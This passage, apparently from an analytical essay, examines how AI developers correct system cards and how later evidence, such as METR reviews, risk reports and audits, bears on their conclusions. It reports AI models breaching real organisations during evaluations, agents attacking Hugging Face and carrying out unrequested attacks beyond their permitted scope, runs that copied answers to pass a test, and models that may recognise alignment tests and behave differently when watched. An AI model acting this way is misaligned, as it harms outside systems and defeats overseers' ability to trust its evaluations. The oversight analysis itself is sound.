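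Most corrections to a card clearly don't affect the release decision, and typographical changes can share one line. When a developer corrects a dangerous-capability test, a safeguard or a risk rating, it becomes important to explain whether the correction affects that decision. Outsiders often can't work this out for themselves because they don't know how much weight the company gave to each result.

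In the example of the hacking test, the record might read: "Success rate corrected from 41% to 31%. The scorer had counted ten runs in which the model copied the answer. We had applied our full cyber safeguards at the higher figure and are keeping them." Suppose instead that the company had released the model without those safeguards because the reported rate was 31%, and the corrected rate was 41%. The company would then have to explain in the last sentence whether the release was still justified. If it didn't know yet, it could say so and give a date for its answer.

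The record should also link to the previous file. Developers that signed the EU code already have to keep much of this information for the AI Office. Publishing an old description of a weak safeguard could help an attacker if some customers still use the version with that safeguard, so a developer could reasonably withhold the passage until those customers have moved to the new version.

A detailed record of corrections can make a careful developer look worse than a careless one. Anthropic listed more than a dozen corrections to the Fable 5 card in just over two weeks, while a company that quietly replaced its PDF would appear to have made none. If journalists and regulators counted corrections as failures, they would encourage developers to stop listing them. It would be fairer to compare stored copies of a card and measure what share of the changes the developer disclosed. Anthropic disclosed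 every change in the introduction to the Opus 4.6 card.

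## When later evidence contradicts a card

Evidence that arrives after release can undermine a card's conclusions as well as its numbers. A developer may judge that a model is below a capability threshold or that its alignment risk is very low, then learn something that puts the judgement in doubt. In five cases from 2026, the new evidence appeared in a risk report, a prospectus, the next model's card or a separate audit rather than in the original card.

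### A threshold for faster AI research

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy includes a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up the company's own research. Faster research brings more powerful models sooner and leaves less time to check each one. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that by the time Anthropic reaches the threshold, it plans to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development and to have made its models harder to steal. "RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems.

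*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes two conditions in the version of the policy that took effect in July 2026. The first requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" its models' capabilities to improve twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research. The second requires that AI plausibly caused the acceleration, rather than more computing power or other inputs.

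Anthropic's earlier verdicts on this risk had drawn criticism. In its February 2026 risk report, the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Even if all 16 had given the same answer and been chosen at random, the 95% interval would have allowed for up to about 19% of a much larger staff to disagree. In May, METR (2026) found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. It criticised the survey's size, questions and framing, and thought Anthropic had overlooked that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

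The contents page of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the policy changes, so the February and August conclusions are not fully comparable. In August the company wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it didn't believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic kept its "low" rating for this risk, but with less conviction than before because its best task-based tests were saturated.

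### METR's findings in November

METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and published two documents on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed what it called Anthropic's "early warning threshold". The two judgements are compatible because a company sets an early warning threshold below the point where the danger is high. If METR is right, Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold when it published several cards between July and November.

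The other document covers the company's progress up to October. METR measured it with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores. According to results quoted by thezvi, scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judged more broadly that capabilities on well-specified tasks were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

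METR was confident that the acceleration didn't come from faster growth in training computation. According to Rodriguez, METR's best guess was that Anthropic's own use of AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. That share affects how the figures relate to Anthropic's August statement. If progress is 1.9 times the old rate and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, progress without AI would have been 1.18 times the old rate. The speed-up is therefore 1.9 times compared with the past, but about 1.6 times compared with a present without AI. Cotra's summary of the threshold uses the comparison with the past.

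Anthropic staff reported much larger gains. Those who used the most capable internal model estimated, on average, that it made them around 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the report, explains how such a figure could be consistent with the pace of progress only doubling. Capabilities depend on training computation and on better algorithms, which get more out of each unit of computation. If computation keeps growing at the same pace, algorithms have to supply all the acceleration. They must improve three times as fast for the overall pace to double if they accounted for half of earlier progress, or 2.5 times as fast if they accounted for two-thirds.

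Researchers also need computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that labour and experimental computing matter equally, so algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labour when computing stays fixed. Making progress two to three times as fast then takes four to nine times as much labour. She raises the estimate to about ten times as much because the easiest improvements run out sooner when research speeds up.

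The same formula gives a rough check on METR's view of July. A few months earlier, when staff were using Claude Mythos 5, they had reported gains about half as large. A sixfold gain in labour implies algorithmic progress about 2.4 times as fast, and total progress 1.7 to 2 times as fast. That is close enough to the threshold to make an earlier crossing plausible. But the productivity figures come from informal polls and interviews, and METR had criticised Anthropic in May for relying on a survey.

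Outsiders can't check much of METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind it. METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's researchers were also very uncertain. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He defended the redactions by saying the details could help other developers go faster, and promised a report on where Anthropic stood in relation to its policy.

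### The verdict in the Mythos 5.2 card

Four days later, Anthropic published the card for Claude Mythos 5.2. Estimates of the acceleration had been rising for weeks, and Anthropic's was 1.88, almost the same as METR's. But Anthropic judged that the model had not met the threshold.

| Date in 2026 | Document | Estimated acceleration | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 September | Claude Opus 5.5 card | At least 1.5 | Not given |
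| October | Claude Haiku 5.5 card | About 1.7 | Not given |
| 5 November | METR's assessment | 1.9 | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| 9 November | Claude Mythos 5.2 card | 1.88 | 1.62 to 2.28 |

The first two figures come from Zvi Mowshowitz's thezvi, which gives no intervals for them and attributes the increase from 1.7 to 1.9 to the inclusion of newer internal models. The rise from September to November therefore doesn't show that research sped up by that much in seven weeks, because part of it came from adding models that the public could not see.

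Anthropic also revised its account of the trend, writing in the Mythos 5.2 card, as quoted on thezvi, that a change of slope now fitted the index scores better than the "one-time jump in capabilities" it had previously reported. Suppose a company's models normally gain 10 points a year and then gain 19 in one year. The next year's gain would fall back to 10 after a one-time jump but stay at 19 after a change of slope. Anthropic therefore needed the scores of later models to tell the two apart, and only the change of slope suggests lasting acceleration.

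Whether an estimate of 1.88 counts as below 2 depends on how the company treats uncertainty. Anthropic refitted the trend 100 times, and 32 of the refits gave a factor of 2 or more, so the data clearly could not rule out that progress had doubled. The exact probability of a doubling may not be 32%, because the refits can't account for every source of error, such as a flaw in the index itself.

Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic should have treated the threshold as met. If a company must take precautions at a factor of 2 and can't rule out 2, he thinks it can't confidently claim to be below the threshold. He sees Anthropic's other reasons as a motivated search for a way to avoid that conclusion.

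Anthropic has a reasonable reply to part of this. Its central estimate and METR's were both below 2, and the company described its assessment as uncertain. It was also judging the effect of only one model. Mowshowitz himself notes that Mythos 5.2 is a variant of Model 3, while METR's estimate included the newer Model 4. If Model 4 caused some of the acceleration, the effect of Mythos 5.2 alone would be smaller.

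The disagreement is partly about the burden of proof, because the policy's "observe or expect" doesn't specify how sure Anthropic has to be. The rule would have applied by November at the latest if it only requires that Anthropic can't exclude a doubling, but it might not have if a doubling must be more likely than not.

### The statement to investors

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the same time. On 26 October it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which US law requires before such a sale, and then amended it twice.

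Anthropic warned in the amendment of 2 November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. It had not identified any current model as exceeding the threshold and was still evaluating the data, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*. The company also wrote that it did not expect to be able to safely use Claude to design and build new frontier models without meaningful human oversight.

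On 10 November, one day after publishing the Mythos 5.2 card, Anthropic amended the filing again. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) describes the amendment mainly as setting the price range, $70 to $78 a share. The amendment also contained a new determination that Anthropic had met the threshold, which the company based on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

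Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, argues that the card and the filing can both be true, since the card is about a single model and the filing is about the direction of the company's research. The wording of the policy supports him. Anthropic meets the threshold if it either observes or expects a doubling, so it can deny having observed one and still meet the threshold because it expects one.

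The same wording shows a weakness in the card. If an expectation is enough to meet the threshold, evidence about what Mythos 5.2 had done so far could never establish that Anthropic was below it. As Cotra summarises it, the policy concerns the pace of the company's progress, not the contribution of one model, so Anthropic addressed a narrower question in the card than its policy requires.

The line between observation and expectation is also less clear than the filing suggests. A company knows its "overall rate of progress" largely by observing it. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training Model 4 in September and October. "Future models" is therefore ambiguous too, because by 10 November the company could already test a model that customers would have considered a future one. If Anthropic counted Model 4 as a future model, its expectation rested partly on test results it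 already had.

The two documents therefore don't contradict each other on the facts, but the card was a poor guide to Anthropic's position under its own policy. Someone who read only the card would have concluded that the threshold had not yet been met. Anthropic could have prevented this with one sentence, since it had told investors a week earlier that it might be about to meet the threshold. Zinner was still quoting the card's original assessment on 12 November, two days after the new determination.

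Anthropic later delayed its next model's pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. Amodei announced the delay on 30 November, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. The company also moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. Amodei described the delay as a proactive step towards a higher standard of safety and said no incident had prompted it. The delay's timing fits with the determination, but that alone doesn't show that the threshold caused it.

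### Anthropic's incidents and its alignment rating

A card's rating of alignment risk can become outdated because of what other models do. In the card for Claude Opus 5, published on 24 July 2026, Anthropic called the risk very low. Six days later, it disclosed that Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and a model it used only internally had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. The earliest breach was in April, well before the card was published, but the people who wrote the card may not have known about it.

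Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August, covering the period to 15 July. It raised its rating of catastrophic risk from misalignment to "low", from "very low" in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The card for Claude Fable 5.1, published on 1 September, also has the "low" rating.

The higher rating in the August report does not necessarily mean that the breaches had proved the earlier rating wrong. The report also covers Model 2, an internal model that Anthropic had no plans to release. If Model 2 was riskier than Opus 5, both the report's "low" rating for the group and the card's "very low" rating for Opus 5 could be correct.

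The breaches are evidence about test isolation as well as the models' inclinations. If testers misconfigure a hacking test and the model reaches a real computer, the isolation failed first. Anthropic lists sandboxing during training and evaluations among its safeguards in the August report, so the breaches are direct evidence of how much protection sandboxing provides. They are also evidence about alignment if the model had signs that the target was real and carried on. A card should discuss isolation and alignment separately, because better network settings would fix only the isolation problem.

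The history of the Mythos 5 card makes the change harder to follow. On 25 June, Anthropic corrected the rating in the card's summary from "low" to "very low". Seven weeks later, in its August risk report, it rated a group that included Mythos 5 as "low". That is higher than the rating in the corrected card but the same as the rating in the first edition. The recorded June corrections can't explain the increase, since Anthropic made them before it disclosed the breaches, so the explanation has to come from the risk report.

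Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this part of the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They called their review relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. This let them assess the company's reasoning, but they did not have the wider access that Anthropic later promised to outside evaluators.

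Later cards build on the risk report. The August argument consists of eight main claims, such as that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. In the Mythos 5.2 card, Anthropic explained which of these claims the new model had changed. According to thezvi, Anthropic treated five as intact. It found stronger covert capabilities and considered two other claims weaker, but it kept its conclusion because it believed the remaining evidence was more than sufficient.

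This method allows short updates and shows readers which parts of the argument have changed. Mowshowitz likes it but fears that Anthropic will dismiss each small change and keep relying on an argument after it has stopped being credible. Suppose a conclusion depends on a claim that Anthropic is 95% sure of, and each of five new models lowers its confidence by 4 percentage points. No single card would contain an alarming change, but the company's confidence would have fallen to 75%. Anthropic could guard against this by comparing each new model with the original argument as well as with the previous model.

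### Filters that did not run

The August report also corrected an earlier account of Anthropic's safeguards. In May 2025, the company first deployed models with classifiers that block help with biological weapons. From then until April 2026, the classifiers did not run on conversations with its contractors. The Next Web puts the number of these conversations at 133 million and considers the gap more serious than the change in the alignment rating.

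When Anthropic discovered the gap, which it had missed at the time, it retroactively raised its assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, though to no higher than "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*.

No capability test would have revealed this problem. A card can accurately report how often a classifier blocks dangerous requests in a test and still give the wrong impression if some conversations never pass through the classifier. Suppose a classifier blocks 99% of the dangerous requests it checks but covers only 95% of conversations. If dangerous requests are equally common in covered and uncovered conversations, about 6% will get through, not 1%. The number of people affected also matters. Contractors are a smaller and more easily identified group than the general public, so the share of dangerous requests among them may have been lower.

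A developer that describes a safeguard in a card should therefore state which users it covers and how the developer checks that it is running. When someone finds a gap, the developer should also add a note to each card that relied on the safeguard, because a customer who looks up an older model has no reason to search a later 186-page risk report.

Anthropic disclosed these problems itself. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi), Mowshowitz called the report a moderately positive update, provided that the company had not silently left out the worst problems. He had expected mistakes at least as bad as these, but had not expected Anthropic to reveal all of them.

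### OpenAI's test of staying within scope

OpenAI reported later evidence about GPT-5.6 Sol in the card for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. After OpenAI agents taking part in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI built a test of whether a model stays within the scope of its task. The card lists a rate of 48.2% for Sol and 0.0% for Astra, apparently the share of cases in which each model went beyond what it had permission to do.

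The original card for GPT-5.6 Sol could not have included this result because the test did not exist yet. Running a new test on an older model is good practice, and it gave OpenAI a baseline for judging Astra. But people who still use Sol most need the 48.2% figure, and they are more likely to read Sol's card than Astra's.

Astra's 0.0% should also come with the number of runs. If there were no failures in 100 runs, the 95% interval for the true failure rate would extend to 3.7%, compared with about 0.4% for no failures in 1,000 runs. Because OpenAI designed the test in response to a known incident, a perfect score is better evidence that Astra avoids similar mistakes than that it respects limits in general.

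On 28 September, AISI published results that seem to conflict with OpenAI's test, in which Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol. In AISI's simulations, a pre-release version of Astra completed an unrequested software supply-chain attack against targets outside the permitted scope in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The two tests differed enough that their results don't contradict each other. AISI tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, so the figure is not the rate customers would see. The tasks also differed, and a model that has learned to keep to an explicit list of permitted targets may still overreach when it finds an unexpected route to its goal.

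AISI's measure also combines inclination with skill, because it counts completed attacks. Suppose both models attempted a forbidden attack in 40% of runs. If Sol succeeded in about 16% of its attempts and Astra in 73%, they would score 6.3% and 29.2% even though they were equally inclined to break the rules. The rate of attempts would show whether Astra was less willing to stay within bounds or only better at hacking. Completed attacks matter in either case to anyone whose system the model might attack.

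The outside tests in the Astra card covered prompt injection, which Gray Swan tested, and attempts by others to get round the model's refusals. AISI instead measured what the model did when nobody pushed it to misbehave. A model can resist every attacker and still take a forbidden shortcut on its own, so good results against attackers provide little reassurance about how it behaves without them.

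AISI's findings still matter for interpreting the card, because AISI showed that Astra, at least without the classifiers, could often exceed its scope in another setting. OpenAI's 0.0% therefore does not prove that it had solved this problem. The most useful addition to the card would be AISI's result next to OpenAI's, with the version, safeguards and task for each.

### Scores from flawed benchmarks

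Sometimes the later evidence concerns the benchmark itself. SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming problems taken from real software projects. The model edits the code, and hidden tests check whether it has fixed the problem. Many AI developers used the score to show how good their models were at software engineering.

On 23 February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the 138 benchmark problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that frontier models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training, and concluded that the benchmark had lost its value as a measure of coding ability.

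The audited problems make up 27.6% of the benchmark, and about 82 of them are faulty, so at least 16.4% of the whole benchmark is faulty. A model could still score above 83.6%, because a faulty test may accept one correct solution and reject another, and a model that remembers the original solution from its training data is more likely to produce the one that passes. Faulty tests therefore lower scores, while exposure to the solutions during training raises them.

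Removing the faulty problems can change each model's score by a different amount, so adding a fixed number of points to the printed scores won't correct them. Suppose model A solved 400 of the 500 problems, including 20 of the 82 faulty ones, and model B solved 390, including 2 of the faulty ones. A leads by 80% to 78% on the full benchmark, but B leads by 92.8% to 90.9% on the 418 remaining problems. A developer can recalculate its score this way only if it has kept the result for each problem, and the remaining problems may still include some that the model saw in training.

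OpenAI also audited SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind, in 2026. A newer benchmark that replaces an old one needs checking too.

Auditing a benchmark doesn't change the cards that already report its scores. Anthropic's BrowseComp corrections in March concerned leaked answers in its own runs. If a benchmark that many companies use is flawed, each company would have to decide separately to annotate its old cards. The printed score would still accurately record what the model achieved on the flawed test. A dated note beside the score, linking to the audit, would warn readers and keep the original result.

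## Who can check a card, and what follows if it is wrong

The developer's own staff are the most likely to know that a card is wrong, while the officials who can punish a false statement often start with little more than the published text. The information available to watchdog groups, outside evaluators and auditors falls somewhere between the two.

| Who checks | What they can see | What they can force a developer to do |
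|---|---|---|
| Watchdogs and journalists | The card and other public documents | Nothing, but they can complain to officials |
| Outside evaluators | Whatever the developer agrees to show them | Only what their agreement provides for |
| Employees | Most of the evidence in their own area | Nothing, but the law protects some who report violations |
| Auditors | Internal records, to a depth that varies with the audit | Little, unless a law requires the audit |
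| Officials | Public text, confidential filings and anything they demand | Hand over documents, and in some cases pay a penalty |

### The complaint over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute over SB 53 began when a watchdog read OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding agent. OpenAI published the card on 5 February 2026, five weeks after the law took effect. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), this was the first launch OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable, but took the precaution because the model had passed all three of its warning tests and the company couldn't rule out the capability.

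The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had failed to follow its own framework. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, explains that the framework requires special safeguards for models with high cyber risk, meant to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said that OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place before deployment. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, so a developer that doesn't could be penalized.

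OpenAI replied that the safeguards weren't required. It wrote in the card that it had intended them only for models that combine High cyber capability with "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods. A model that is good at hacking but can't pursue a plan for long would have trouble stealing its own weights or sabotaging research unnoticed.

OpenAI also admitted in the card that the framework's wording was ambiguous and could give readers the impression that High cyber capability alone triggered the safeguards for internal use. It promised to clarify this in future versions. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. Nolan reports that the Midas Project thought OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the launch.

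The timing is the weakest part of OpenAI's position. SB 53 lets a company change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification, so OpenAI could have added the autonomy condition in January. Instead, it explained the condition in a note near the end of the card for the first model for which it mattered. Readers can't check what the company originally meant, though the timing doesn't prove that OpenAI invented the condition for this release.

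### What the card offered on autonomy

Even on OpenAI's reading, the company needed reason to believe that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. It wrote that it had no robust test or threshold for this ability and had relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, which measures how well a model completes command-line tasks. The card doesn't give the model's TerminalBench score or the score that would have counted as long-range autonomy. A spokesperson told Nolan that internal experts, including OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the conclusion.

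The card's other results are mixed, but two from Irregular, an outside security company, support OpenAI. The model solved none of the multi-stage cyber scenarios Irregular gave it. On Irregular's other challenges, the agent often gave up or asked for hints against its instructions, and the testers had to restart it.

On OpenAI's own simulated networks, however, the model completed 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with 8 for GPT-5.2-Codex, and OpenAI wrote that this suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also saw the model find new results after tens of hours of analysis and at least 50 million tokens. The network result is weaker evidence of autonomy than the score suggests, because the model passed a scenario if it succeeded in any of 16 attempts. A model with a 10% chance of success on each independent attempt would pass about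 81% of the time, so a high pass rate doesn't show that the model could work reliably alone.

OpenAI applied different standards of proof to the two conditions. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule that level out, but as lacking long-range autonomy because it had no evidence of it. That lack of evidence proves little without a good test for autonomy. If OpenAI had applied the first standard to autonomy too, it would have found it much harder to justify leaving out the safeguards, even on its own reading of the framework.

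The choice of reading had practical consequences. OpenAI already monitored its staff's use of the model, but it reviewed the activity afterwards, and it acknowledged in the card that this did not prevent harm well enough to be an adequate safeguard for internal deployment. It did take the monitoring as a sign that the model had little tendency to misbehave. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, also found low rates of covert misbehaviour, but found the model much better at sabotage than its predecessors. It warned that this could weaken safety arguments that depend on a model being incapable of harm.

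California's attorney general could investigate the case, but the office would neither confirm nor deny that it was doing so when Nolan asked in February. The Midas Project raised a serious question by comparing two public documents. Answering it would require the drafts of the framework, the TerminalBench results and the Safety Advisory Group's reasoning, and OpenAI hadn't published any of these.

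### METR's terms of access

An outside evaluator can see some of that material if the developer agrees. On 14 October 2026, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, let evaluators publish their assessments promptly, and disclose redactions and limits on access. The next day, Anthropic announced an arrangement with METR. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They did not have access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

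Under this arrangement, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or its own practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what was redacted. Anthropic compared the arrangement to banking supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors inside the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. But Anthropic chose METR and agreed to the terms voluntarily, whereas a bank can't dismiss its inspectors.

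Other evaluators have fewer rights. Anthropic is creating three tiers of evaluator, and only METR is in the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less information but can publish without approval. Those in the lowest carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. A favourable review from that tier is weaker evidence than one from METR, because readers can't know whether Anthropic would have allowed an unfavourable one to be published. A card that mentions "external testing" should therefore state whether the tester was free to publish.

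Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic became more open during the negotiations, according to a person familiar with them.

METR also depends on the companies it examines. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and tokens for its work, according to METR's *Featured Research*. An evaluator that needs a company's permission for its next study has a reason to stay on good terms with that company. METR has still published unwelcome findings. In May, for example, it concluded that an Anthropic risk report didn't adequately support its own conclusion about automated research.

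Access lets evaluators study systems that have no card. For a report published in May, METR examined the most capable internal models that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had in February and March 2026, around the time OpenAI was defending its view of GPT-5.3-Codex. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarizes one conclusion, that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without people knowing. The summary covers the companies together, so it doesn't show whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy, but it makes OpenAI's lack of a robust test harder to excuse.

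### Conclusions without evidence

METR's November assessment of how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating shows that an outside evaluator with access can learn a lot that may not reach the public. METR worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, with data on training, computing power and unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The project was separate from the embedded arrangement, and its looser redaction rules let Anthropic remove any non-public information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

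METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether a finding depended on them, and it could freely state its main conclusions about risk. METR's published assessment included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information. Readers therefore know roughly where the gaps are, which is more than they know about most cards.

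An evaluator that publishes its evidence as well as its conclusions lets readers form their own opinion. For example, METR was able to report that only 16 people had answered the February survey of Anthropic staff, so anyone could work out how weakly the survey supported a claim about the whole company. If Anthropic had redacted that number, readers would have known only that Anthropic considered the risk low and METR considered the argument poor, and they would have had to choose between the two on reputation alone.

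According to Infobae, METR concedes that its November report does not make the evidence transparent and that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than would be ideal. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them on commercial as well as safety grounds.

His argument is strong for a description of a new training method and weaker for a count of survey responses or the width of a confidence interval. Outsiders can't tell how much of the redacted material is of each kind. Another evaluator with the same access could review the redactions and report what share of them would help a competitor.

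Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the science of losing control of AI is too young for outsiders to rely on anyone's judgement of private evidence. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control, and a good score on an alignment test may mean only that training taught the model to do well on such tests. An expert in a mature field can apply an agreed method and report the answer, but researchers in this field still have to argue about the method, and they can't do that without seeing the data.

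Someone who can read the private version of a report can still catch differences that nobody else could. Anthropic wrote in its public August risk report that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below a factor of 2, and it considered that estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from figures in the private version that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

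The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate but left out the uncertainty, which mattered because the company's own threshold was a factor of 2. Without METR's access, outsiders would have had no reason to ask about the omission.

### David Robinson's resignation

Employees don't need to negotiate access to the evidence they work with. David Robinson led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, oversaw 12 of them for frontier launches, and led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework. According to thezvi, he was the lead writer of the GPT-6 Astra card. He resigned after three and a half years and published "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken" in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026.

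Robinson mainly criticized iterative deployment, OpenAI's practice of releasing a system, finding its problems in use and then strengthening the safeguards. According to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*, he argued that this practice makes periodic failures inevitable and that the failures become more serious as models become more capable. He cited the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI agents and later disclosures of misbehaviour.

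Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) quotes the employee as saying that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error". He wanted AI developers to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with slow planning and several layers of protection, so that one human mistake can't cause a disaster. As far as he knew, he had never worked with anyone at OpenAI who had experience making aircraft fly safely or preventing reactor meltdowns.

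He also called for new science to establish whether models will make safe choices when nobody is watching. According to Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, he warned that the latest models may recognise an alignment test, aim for a good score and then behave differently in real use. If so, a card's writers could report every alignment score correctly and still not know what the scores predict.

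OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company was working to keep its models from becoming more capable than it could safely manage. He said it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. He also said OpenAI was strengthening security in its test environments, working more with outside evaluators and improving real-time monitoring. OpenAI had cancelled the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra five days before the essay appeared, which supports his point about holding models back.

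Joshua Achiam, who works at OpenAI, went further than the company's statement. In comments quoted by thezvi, he called the core of Robinson's critique "substantial and correct" and wrote that practices that worked for the models of 2025 no longer prevent serious incidents. His agreement is useful evidence because he still had a job at the company to lose. Robinson acknowledged in the essay that he had hired a public relations firm, but said that the decision to speak was his alone. The firm's involvement may explain why the essay spread so widely, but it doesn't affect whether his critique was right.

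In the reported passages, Robinson complains that OpenAI wasn't careful enough about the systems described in the 12 reports. He doesn't accuse the company of printing a false result in any of them. Honestly reporting weak safeguards in a card wouldn't make them stronger.

He could still help resolve the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. He led the team that drafted the framework, so he probably knows whether the team originally meant High cyber capability alone to trigger the safeguards. Former staff usually owe their employer confidentiality, so a confidential report to the attorney general would be a better way to disclose such details than a magazine essay. However, SB 53's special whistleblower protections might not cover a person who writes system cards.

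### A proposal for auditing

Auditors would have the same access as an evaluator, but they would apply fixed standards and be more independent. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define an audit as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. They argue that publishing more information can't create enough trust by itself, because many important details should stay confidential and need an expert to interpret them.

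The researchers propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit justifies. At level 1, which they describe as the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At level 2, auditors use more non-public information and examine risks across the whole company. They assume less at level 3 and less again at level 4, where they could rule out significant deception by the company. The researchers recommend level 1 for frontier AI generally and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They don't think levels 3 and 4 are feasible yet.

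These levels would make the word "verified" in a card more informative. Suppose a developer reports that its classifier blocks 99% of dangerous requests. A level 1 auditor might check the calculation using results the company supplied. An auditor with more access could look for users whose conversations never reached the classifier. Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons did not cover its contractors' conversations for almost a year, and only the second check could find such a gap.

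Brundage and colleagues also want each finding to come with a list of the assumptions behind it and to expire when one of them stops being true. For example, an auditor might accept a prompt-injection result only while the model has no access to email. If the developer connected the model to email, the finding would lapse without anyone having to prove it wrong. This would suit agents well, since developers can change an agent's tools much faster than they can publish a new card.

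To protect auditors' independence, the proposal would have them disclose their financial relationships, work under standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient firm, and wait before moving between audit and industry jobs. A separate body would supervise them, as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board does for the auditors of American listed companies. The full report would go to the company's board and sometimes to regulators, while the public might see only a summary or a redacted version. Outside readers would therefore have to trust the auditor, much as they now have to trust METR.

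An auditor could already check many of the factual claims in a card, such as whether the developer tested the checkpoint it named, ran the number of attempts it reported, counted the cheating runs correctly and switched on the safeguards it described. Cotra thinks that talk of "auditing" and "verifying" is premature because companies don't make structured claims about risk that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute. She is right about a claim such as "the risk from misalignment is very low", but audits could begin with the factual claims while researchers keep arguing about how to measure the larger risks.

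### What officials can compel

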